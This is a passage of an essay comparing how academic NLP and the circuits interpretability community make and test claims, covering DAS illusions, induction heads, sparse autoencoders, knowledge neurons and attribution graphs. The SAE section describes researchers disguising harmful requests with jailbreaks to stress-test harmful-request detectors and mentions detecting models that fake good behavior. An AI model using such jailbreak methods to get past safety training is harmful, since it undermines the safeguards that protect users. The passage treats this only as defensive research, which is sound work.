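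A control task cannot show whether a model uses the information a probe finds, so NLP researchers turned to interventions to test this. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Giulianelli and colleagues were using interventions to validate probes in 2018, two years before the Circuits thread began. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues presented in 2020, researchers remove a property from the activations and check whether the model's predictions change. So the charge that academic interpretability finds only correlations was already out of date when Nanda's community took up language models, although it fit many individual papers.

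### How a patch can mislead

The usual roles were reversed in late 2023, when circuits researchers said that a causal method from the NLP side produced false positives. Many researchers think models store a concept as a direction, a pattern across many neurons. Atticus Geiger and colleagues had developed the method, distributed alignment search (DAS), to find such directions. DAS trains a direction until patching activations along it from one prompt into another makes the model behave as if the concept had changed.

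Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can work even if the model never uses that direction. They had published an earlier version of the argument on LessWrong.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B. The first number differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. Later layers do use the second number, but it is 0 for both prompts. Patching either number alone from A into B therefore leaves the output unchanged.

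Suppose a researcher now patches along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1). This moves B's activation parallel to the diagonal until it is as far along that direction as A's, which takes it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the vertical number is now 1, a value it never has on either prompt. The patch has used a horizontal difference that doesn't affect the output to produce a vertical change that doesn't normally occur. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model stores the difference between A and B along the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues call the horizontal direction "causally disconnected", the vertical one "dormant", and the mistaken conclusion an "interpretability illusion".

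An MLP layer has many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so changes along at least three-quarters of the dimensions don't affect the layer's output.

The researchers looked for the illusion in the IOI task, using a direction for whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. They ran DAS in two places, the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after it. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then removed the part of each direction that they took to be causally disconnected, and patched again:

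| What the researchers patched | Average drop in preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction lost almost none. Patching the whole MLP layer even made the model slightly more confident of the right name. In another test, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which cannot have learned anything about names, and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

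They found the same pattern when they made GPT-2 XL give a false location for a landmark. The pattern may explain why other researchers could edit a fact by changing layers that did not seem to store it.

### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that a model's activations naturally vary in ways that later layers partly ignore, so even a good direction may have a disconnected part. In their view, such a part reflects the network's geometry and doesn't make an explanation false.

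Wu and colleagues supported this with a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, so its output is x. Makelov and colleagues had called the direction of the third number, (0, 0, 1), genuine. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives the correct output, 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched again, the output was only 1.8, so by that test the genuine direction would be an illusion.

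The calculation is flawed because removing the disconnected part leaves a shorter vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is part of why the patch is weaker. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction with a vector of length one. With the vector rescaled to that length, the hidden numbers become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the genuine direction passes. Rescaling therefore makes the apparent illusion smaller, contrary to the claim in a footnote of the reply that it would make the illusion larger.

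The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test in this network, because the network has only one output and removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves the same line. The toy network illustrates the illusion well, but it can't be used to check whether the test for it is reliable.

Wu and colleagues had a stronger case about the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, while in their own work they routinely saw much higher figures, including about 85% on a reasoning task. They would have treated 4.2% as a failure to find anything, so a researcher using their measure would not have been misled by this direction.

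They also distrusted the average drop in preference, because it can look large when nothing important has changed. If a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its preference has halved, but its answer is the same. But GPT-2 small favors the right name by about 33 to 1 on an average IOI sentence, and a 46.7% drop in preference would leave it at about 6 to 1. That is a real effect even if the answer stays the same, and Makelov and colleagues had pointed out that several such effects together could change the answer.

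The landmark experiment had a clearer weakness, because the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction may just return the one answer it was trained on, and that many directions could probably do this. They wanted researchers to train a direction on many examples and test it on new ones. The IOI experiment avoids this problem, because Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

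When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, their results nearly matched the originals. Patching the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers, while patching the MLP flipped 4%. They agreed that the MLP contains hardly any information about name position. The two sides mainly disagreed about what to call a patch that works there anyway, and how often such a patch would mislead a careful researcher.

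Makelov and colleagues established that a successful patch is not enough to show where a model stores something. Wu and colleagues made a good case that some of the examples would not have passed ordinary checks, but they did not show that the illusion was harmless. The exchange was friendlier than the titles suggest. All three of the original authors commented on a draft of the reply, in which Wu and colleagues credit them with advancing the field.

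### Later tests of the illusion

Christopher Potts, who had co-written the reply, later helped show that the underlying worry was justified. In 2025, Grant, Potts and colleagues found that common interventions, including DAS, often push activations away from those the model produces naturally. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

Such a change can be harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues call the second case "pernicious". They demonstrated it in small artificial examples but did not settle how to recognize it in a real model.

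In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed that problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. After a successful patch, Liu and Chen could switch a pathway off to see whether the patch had depended on it.

DAS easily found the planted pathways. On a task about "he" and "she", the pathways supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of successful patches when DAS had trained with them present. These figures exclude the hardest kind of pathway, in which every neuron stays within its normal range. Checking whether a patched activation looked normal helped little, because patches that worked through a hidden pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine patches were.

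The problem was much rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on individual neurons going outside their usual range. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception: when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions that carried the real signal, about 30% of DAS's successes on a grammar task appeared to depend on neurons going outside that range.

These results partly support both sides. Training a direction to produce an effect can find a false pathway whenever one is available, as Makelov and colleagues warned. But Liu and Chen found little sign that this happens often in the older models that both sides had studied or used for similar work, which fits Wu and colleagues' doubts. The low figures are not conclusive, because the detector is unreliable when a hidden pathway uses an unusual combination of neurons that each look normal.

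## How were claims worded, and did they hold up?

Researchers in both communities tell readers how far to trust a result, but in different places and in different amounts of detail. Later researchers have tested three well-known claims closely enough to show whether the original warnings identified the right weakness. Two of the claims, about induction heads and sparse autoencoders, became known largely through web essays. The third, about neurons that store facts, passed peer review at ACL.

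### Ways of stating confidence

Anthropic's team posts short research notes on the Transformer Circuits Thread. In a preface, the team asks readers to treat them "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. The request is worded the same way in the *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 and September 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team copied the format on the Alignment Forum for findings that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper".

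The team is honest in the preface about the general standard, but the preface covers every note equally, so a reader can't tell from it whether a particular graph comes from one run or twenty. The team also warns that it will probably never write a paper about some of these findings, so the lab-meeting version may be the only one anybody can cite.

Many forum authors open a post with an "epistemic status", a line or two on how confident they are and how much work they did. The researcher who assessed the IOI paper gave similar information by disclosing how quickly he had written his assessment. Conference papers almost never include such a note. But one note usually covers a whole post, so readers can't tell which claims the author doubts. An author can also label a post "low confidence" and still give it a confident headline.

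ACL requires a limitations section, and most authors use it to say which models, languages and tasks they did not try. They can meet the requirement without discussing whether their evidence supports the main claim for the ones they did try. The requirement also doesn't limit what they claim in the title or abstract, which are all that many readers see.

Neel Nanda advises authors to inform readers rather than persuade them. This applies to every sentence of a paper, including the title, but nobody checks whether authors follow it. An author who overrates an experiment will also tell readers something false while sincerely trying to inform them.

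### Induction heads: the claim

The induction-heads study, which had Nanda among its core contributors, hedged its main claim with unusual precision. In the abstract, Olsson and colleagues offered "preliminary and indirect evidence" that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. They called their six lines of argument a circumstantial case and warned of subtle confounds. They published anyway because they thought indirect evidence was likely to be common in interpretability, and they wanted to make it normal to report it before it was conclusive.

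They then graded the evidence separately for a weak claim and a strong one, in three kinds of model:

| Claim | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

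This shows the reader exactly which version of the claim is weakest, which a preface or an epistemic status can't do. It does not cover a problem with the term "in-context learning" that the study discusses elsewhere.

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two ways. Many mean few-shot learning, where a prompt contains several worked examples of a task (France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo) and the model has to complete a new one. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, because this did not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. They acknowledged that the measure could not isolate specific behaviors. They also wrote that it correlates, on average, with performance on few-shot tasks, and readers interested in few-shot learning had to rely on that correlation.

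Some of the caution disappeared as others repeated the claim. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) kept part of it, describing induction heads as "assumed critical" and calling for further ablation studies. Another survey, *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), describes the heads as "believed to be critical for enabling in-context learning abilities" but omits the grades and the two meanings.

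### Induction heads: the test

By then, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) had offered a rival explanation. It showed that certain attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. If a researcher averages these heads' outputs over many prompts about, say, capital cities, and adds the result to a run that has no useful examples, the model tends to perform the task anyway. Some of these heads behaved like induction heads, but others did not show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

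Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

- **Induction score.** The researchers fed the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. The score is how much attention the head pays, at each repeated token, to the token that came after it the first time.
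- **Function-vector score.** They took prompts with ten worked examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer taught the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts. The score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

Induction heads and function-vector heads were defined as the top 2% of heads on their respective scores. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. The scores were still related, since in most models a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

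This relationship could have misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads, which seemed to support the 2022 claim. But when they repeated the test and spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

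The result changed when Yin and Steinhardt switched to the 2022 measure, the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this gain more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. They concluded that the choice of measure explains much of the conflict with earlier work.

The strong claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, fails for few-shot learning, at least in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads still matter more than the competing heads under the definition of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues used, but that doesn't show they account for most of it. Olsson and colleagues were right in 2022 to rate their evidence lowest for larger models, where the claim has held up worst. Their remark that the two kinds of in-context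 learning go together has held up less well than those ratings.

Yin and Steinhardt's test was arguably too strict. Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens, so a head that behaves this way and also carries a function vector is still an induction head. Sparing such heads from ablation attributes their entire contribution to function vectors. The original explanation still fails, though, because copying a repeated sequence does not seem to be what makes these heads useful for few-shot tasks.

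Induction heads may also matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy began to rise, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change. They suggest that induction helps the more complex function-vector mechanism develop, but label this a conjecture. Researchers could test it by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

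### Sparse autoencoders: from interpretable to useful

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct a model's activations accurately while using only a few features at a time. They don't choose the features in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each one represents.

Anthropic's essay "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) made the method famous. It reported interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, including some related to deception and dangerous content, and showed that researchers could steer the model by turning features up. The team cautioned that a feature for lying does not mean a model lies, and called the safety findings preliminary. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues wrote in their peer-reviewed NeurIPS paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), that recent work had found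 SAEs to be "an effective technique for unsupervised discovery of interpretable features".

Neither statement was a promise that SAEs would beat simpler tools at a practical task, but many researchers hoped they would and invested heavily in the method. The warnings were about what individual features meant, with little about whether an SAE was worth training.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of that hope on the Alignment Forum. Most of them had also worked on the 2024 paper. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that fakes good behavior, they should already be useful for something.

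They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with public weights. To make it harder, they disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

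Smith and colleagues compared SAE probes with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. An SAE probe is limited to a few features. They expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The opposite happened. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe using the SAE's whole reconstruction lost 0.04 to 0.05 points on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE was discarding some relevant information.

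SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their training data. One of the best SAE features for separating the two datasets responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have learned to look for punctuation. The researchers cleaned the data before running the comparison. They admitted this was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from the cleaning too.

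### Two other tests

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked at many more datasets. SAE probes rarely performed best, and had an advantage mainly when many training labels were wrong, or perhaps when data was scarce. SAEs at first seemed good at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. The researchers hedged explicitly, writing that they "cannot discount SAEs' utility on other tasks". In the preprint, they noted that the earlier positive studies had each examined a single example and had compared SAEs with alternatives of varying quality.

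The third test was AxBench (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues. It found that simple baselines, including prompting, were better than SAEs at steering what a model writes.

The three results are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the probing paper. Only AxBench came from a separate group. But the DeepMind team had good reason to want SAEs to succeed. The probing researchers describe the same hope in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, and say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that vanished when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

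Informal publishing helped the negative results spread. The DeepMind team did not think its findings suited a paper, so without the forum they might have stayed inside the company or come out much later. The first negative results appeared less than a year after "Scaling Monosemanticity". But a forum can spread a premature result just as quickly. The probing researchers posted an earlier version of their work a few months before the paper, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they warned readers that the results were "now substantially more negative".

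The wording of the DeepMind post also matched its evidence well. Smith and colleagues said they would give basic SAE research a lower priority and that the field had probably over-invested in it. They also said that SAEs were not useless and that no single failure should change anyone's mind much. Their possible explanations for the result included that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of basic concepts and that the SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly. A LessWrong curator promoted the post partly because it seemed well calibrated about how far the team had changed their minds.

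### The defenders' reply

Critics replied in the comments and on X that the DeepMind team had tested SAEs on the wrong task. A linear probe needs labeled examples of what it should find, while an SAE needs no labels and so can turn up things nobody thought to look for. One critic argued that this kind of unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something new.

Another reader pointed out that the comparison favored the linear probe. An SAE's features contain less information than the activations they come from, and a detector limited to a few of those features has even less to use. The model's own concept of harmful intent, which the reader called "schmarmful" intent, might also differ slightly from the dataset's. An SAE that found the model's concept would do worse on the test but might be better for understanding the model. The reader suggested testing how well SAEs predict what the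 model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might fail this test, because detectors that depend on only a few concepts might not work better on unfamiliar data. In his view, the experiment tested that idea, so the failure counts against interpretability in general at least as much as against SAEs.

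Marks did not think discovery was the main use either, and attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to it. He cared more about cases where researchers know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. In his example, a classifier guessed people's occupations from their biographies and relied partly on gender. He and his colleagues used SAE features to remove the gender cue without examples labeled by gender.

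He then conceded that simple methods had become competitive here too. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. In an exercise where teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model, searching the training data by meaning was a good substitute for SAEs. These results weaken the case for using SAEs for discovery as well as for probing, because a discovery tool also has to compete with simpler ways of finding the same thing.

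A member of the DeepMind team answered that the probing result was only one reason the team changed its plans. He also cited several failed practical tests, known faults in the SAEs, and the few successes, which seemed niche. He would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than the linear probe, but he thought such a large gap suggested that they had not found the right concepts. He agreed that most of the impressive applications involved discovery, but was unsure whether that justified making SAEs the field's central project.

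By the end, the two sides had moved closer together. Marks was happy to treat SAEs as a kind of "fancy clustering" with some connection to the model's mechanisms, and accepted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should expect much less.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

SAEs are hard to judge partly because nobody knows a real model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got around this by building artificial data from features they had chosen and checking how many of them the SAEs recovered.

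The abstract of the February preprint of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* states that SAEs recover only 9% of the true features. The narrower abstract on the ICML site states that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9%, although they captured around 71% of the variation in the data. The preprint's abstract omits the fourth design, so a reader would have come away with too general a conclusion. The authors may have narrowed the claim because of reviewers or because they had more results.

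The finding matters because researchers had often judged SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, and an SAE can evidently do that fairly well even when most of its features are wrong. The share of wrong features may differ in a real language model, since real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial data.

SAEs therefore remain a tool for exploring models and datasets. The evidence does not support the larger hope that they would reveal the concepts a model really uses, and their advantage over simpler tools is unproven for most practical tasks.

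### Knowledge neurons: the claim

The third case concerns neurons in BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks in a sentence. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues claimed to identify the neurons that express a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. The paper appeared at ACL in 2022.

They looked for these neurons in BERT's MLP layers, which contain almost 37,000 in total. For each neuron, they increased the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 small steps and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer:

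attribution = w × ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw) / ∂w) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of "Dublin", and α runs from 0 to 1. They kept the high-scoring neurons, then discarded any that did not score highly across several phrasings of the same fact. This was meant to remove neurons that respond to a particular word or sentence structure.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 neurons per fact in BERT. The researchers had adjusted the cutoff until the average fell between two and five, so this figure doesn't show how compactly BERT stores facts. It is more informative that two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost no neurons.

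Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. The drop from zeroing is less impressive than it looks, because the method already selects neurons that lower the probability when set to zero. If only one neuron changes at a time, as in the formula, the integral used to select neurons equals the probability with the neuron on minus the probability with it set to zero.

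Two other tests avoid this circularity. In the first, which used sentences from the web, the neurons were much more active when a sentence contained both halves of the fact than when it contained only one. In the second, the researchers tried to rewrite facts by editing about four neurons per fact. BERT changed its answer 48.5% of the time and gave the intended new answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 4.7% and 0% when they edited random neurons.

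Dai and colleagues called these studies preliminary and the editing a proof of concept. They also included a paragraph on limitations, before ACL Rolling Review required one. In it, they wrote that they had tested only fill-in-the-blank questions, facts and one-word answers, and that they did not know whether a model could reason with the stored knowledge. These limitations all concern scope, and the paragraph does not mention the possibility that the neurons store something other than knowledge.

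### Knowledge neurons: the test

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised that possibility in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* and concluded that the idea of knowledge neurons is "at best, an oversimplification". Their paper was a spotlight at ICLR, so the main challenge to this ACL paper came from a machine-learning conference.

They first applied the same method to grammar. English requires "these horses" but "this horse", and they found one neuron in BERT for the plural words and another for the singular ones. These neurons were as easy to locate as those for facts and were in the same upper layers. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely.

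So did "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but doesn't require them, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seemed to track which words tend to appear together, a shallower pattern than the grammatical rule.

Editing the neurons could change a word's probability severalfold, but it flipped at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cited another group's tests on two other models, where the method succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. They judged this too unreliable to support the thesis.

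The original figure of 34.4% falls inside that range. Dai and colleagues had fairly called their rate "nontrivial", and readers of that part of the paper could see that most edits had failed. The later test showed that the measurement was too weak to justify the name "knowledge neurons", but it did not overturn the measurement itself. People remembered the name much better than the number.

Niu and colleagues also examined ROME, a later and more powerful editing method that Kevin Meng and colleagues had based on a similar idea. ROME nearly always changed the answer to the question it was aimed at. Niu and colleagues checked whether the change carried over to a synonym, or to the same fact in reverse:

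| Test of an edited fact | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 96–100% | 100% |
| Synonym | 52% | 58% |
| Fact in reverse | 24–25% | 33–34% |

In one example, after GPT-2 XL was edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. In another, the edited model named Rome as the capital of Canada, but when a prompt began with "Rome", it completed the sentence by saying Rome is the capital of Italy.

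The synonym failures are damaging, because someone who has learned a fact about toothache has learned it about tooth pain. The reversal test is more debatable. A model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, so that editing one would not change the other. Its knowledge would be oddly organized, but the neurons could still hold part of it. Niu and colleagues set a demanding standard for what counts as knowledge, and part of the dispute is about what the word means.

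They proposed calling what the neurons store "token expression patterns". They wrote that researchers would have to examine the whole circuit, including the attention heads, to understand how a model recalls a fact, and they cited the IOI paper as an example of such work. They added that methods for finding circuits were still ad hoc and that researchers had tried them on only a few tasks.

### Why the cases give no error rate

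Researchers retested these three claims because they were famous and somebody suspected a problem. Claims that nobody retested could be more or less reliable, so these three cases cannot establish an error rate for web essays or ACL papers. A single ACL paper also cannot represent peer review.

The original effects mostly held up, but in each case a key term ("in-context learning", "features" or "knowledge") covered more than the experiment had measured. Olsson and colleagues came closest to warning readers, because they explained both meanings of "in-context learning" before choosing one. Reviewers could bring the same warning into limitations sections by asking authors to define the most ambitious word in the title and say which experiment supports it.

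## Can others reproduce the results?

Readers have to take even a carefully worded claim on trust if nobody else can check it. To check a circuit, another researcher needs access to the model, and either the original code and data or a description good enough to rebuild them. The method also has to give similar results when the researcher changes something that shouldn't matter, such as which prompts are in the test set. *Reproduction* means rerunning the original code on the original data, while *replication* means testing the claim with new code, data or models.

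Anthropic's work on Claude is hard for outsiders to reproduce because they cannot download the model. Anyone can download GPT-2 or train a small network at home, but careful researchers have still disagreed about how these networks work internally.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic's team published two essays on the Transformer Circuits Thread about a new way to find circuits. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explained the method and tried it on an 18-layer language model. In the other essay, the team applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

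The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from one particular prompt to its next word. Researchers build one roughly like this:

1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's MLP layers using only a few features at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
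2. They run the model on the prompt and record which features are active. Where the imitation differs from the real layer, they add an "error node" to stand for the difference.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the predicted word, then remove the weak links.
4. They treat the graph as a hypothesis, and test it by changing features to see whether the model's answer changes as expected.

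The team used these graphs to investigate ten aspects of Haiku's behavior, including planning and multi-step reasoning. Outsiders can't carry out any of the four steps on Haiku.

### What others found on open models

Anthropic did release an open-source library, circuit-tracer, for trying the method elsewhere. Anthropic said at the release that two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. The library's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, includes a tutorial that replicates findings from the Haiku essay and runs on free computing time from Google. People who don't write code can make graphs on the website Neuronpedia.

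On August 6, 2025, Lin of Neuronpedia announced a joint report by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, the organization behind Neuronpedia (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). By then, visitors to the site had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

In the joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that the new implementations reproduced many of the original findings. For example, they gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas became active first, followed by features that promote the answer "Austin". The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin.

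Other researchers used the graphs to find results that were not in the original essays. For example, Llama-3.2-1B has features that track where a clause ends and uses them on ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The next words could be "he was arrested", which means the suspect changed the file, or "was discarded", which makes "the file" the subject of a new clause. When researchers altered these features, the model continued the sentence differently.

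The researchers who led Anthropic's essays also co-wrote the joint report, so it is not an independent verdict. The separate implementations by EleutherAI, which wrote its own library, and Goodfire, which built a version for internal use, are better evidence because they show that the method does not depend on a quirk in Anthropic's code. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the case studies with a model's ordinary neurons instead of transcoder features and got similar results.

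### What they could not reproduce

The open models were small, and their mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's. A 2-billion-parameter model may not do some of the things the team studied in Claude. Researchers who fail to find a planning mechanism in such a model therefore learn little about whether Haiku has one.

Lindsey and colleagues also describe problems with the method itself. In many cases the graphs contained so many error nodes that the researchers could not trace the important circuits. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general.

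A transcoder can also give a misleading picture of how a model represents numbers, even if it matches the model's answer on every prompt. Transcoders are trained to preserve information, but not its geometric arrangement. Earlier researchers had evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the attribution graphs showed something more like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs.

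As of August 2025, nobody had reproduced the newest versions of the method on open models, including a version that explains attention. Neuronpedia has since added circuit tracing with attention from the OpenMOSS group.

Even with an open model, starting from scratch involves a lot of data. Storing the activations of every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. Most researchers instead process the data in smaller batches or use the trained transcoders that the five organizations released.

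All this is good evidence that attribution graphs can find real mechanisms in small models. It makes the Haiku findings more believable, but only Anthropic can confirm them.

### The same task in GPT-2

GPT-2's weights are public, so researchers can re-examine old results with new methods. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. Researchers at Goodfire later made an attribution graph for the same prompt.

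They found some features that made sense for the task. One was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers over smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, which is crude but better than chance. Another feature responded to odd numbers by promoting even ones, which seems useless for this task.

Goodfire concluded that the method could find interesting structure with little guidance, but that it might divide up a computation differently from how the model does. Its account had more narrow, special-purpose parts than the 2023 account. The researchers suspected that transcoders produce narrow features because their training pushes them to use few features at a time. Anyone can check this by downloading GPT-2 and comparing the two accounts, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for a disputed mechanism in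 Claude.

### Code and data

ACL Rolling Review has reviewers score a paper's reproducibility from 1 to 5, with separate scores for any datasets and software the authors plan to release. A paper gets a 5 if readers could easily reproduce its results. It gets a 3 if they would have some difficulty, perhaps because the authors left some settings vague, and a 2 if the work depends on data that nobody outside the authors' institution can get. A study of Claude's internals would probably get a 2 at best, since outsiders can't get the model either.

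These scores supplement the compulsory checklist, in which authors disclose details such as their settings and number of runs. But reviewers judge reproducibility from the paper and don't have to run anything. They can also give a good score to software that the authors have only promised to release.

Publishing a web essay doesn't require releasing code or data. Anthropic's team has sometimes released more than usually accompanies a conference paper, including circuit-tracer and the code and demonstration for the J-lens. But in both cases the company chose what to share, and people can use the tools only on models other than Anthropic's.

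Authors who go through peer review may also withhold their code until the paper is published. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) is a preprint on why small changes to an input can fool a neural network. Its project page described the paper as under review and promised code "upon publication", so readers of the preprint couldn't yet rerun the experiments.

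Academic NLP has a poor record on reproduction. In *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021), Anya Belz and colleagues collected 513 pairs of original and reproduced scores, of which only about one in seven matched exactly. In 2023, Belz and a large group of colleagues looked for studies to repeat in which people had rated a system's output. Only 13% of the papers had studies that were practical to repeat and for which the group could get enough information.

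These figures are less damaging to interpretability than they sound. An exact match is a strict test because a score that changes from 81.2 to 81.3 fails, even though the difference wouldn't matter to readers. Most circuits papers don't use human ratings, and neither study was about interpretability. The figures do show that peer review and a public dataset don't guarantee that others can reproduce a result. Circuits researchers don't seem to have a comparable count, so it is impossible to say which community does better.

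### When small choices change the circuit

A researcher who has the model, the code and the data may still get a different circuit from the one originally reported if she removes a component in a slightly different way.

In a hypothetical model, an attention head adds 10 to some quantity on every prompt, plus or minus 1 depending on which name is correct. Later layers were trained with the 10 present. If a researcher sets the head's output to zero, she also removes the 10, and the model may break down completely. If she replaces the output with its average, she removes only the plus or minus 1. The head therefore looks vital in the first test and minor in the second, and a circuit that leaves it out can get a terrible or an excellent faithfulness score depending on the test.

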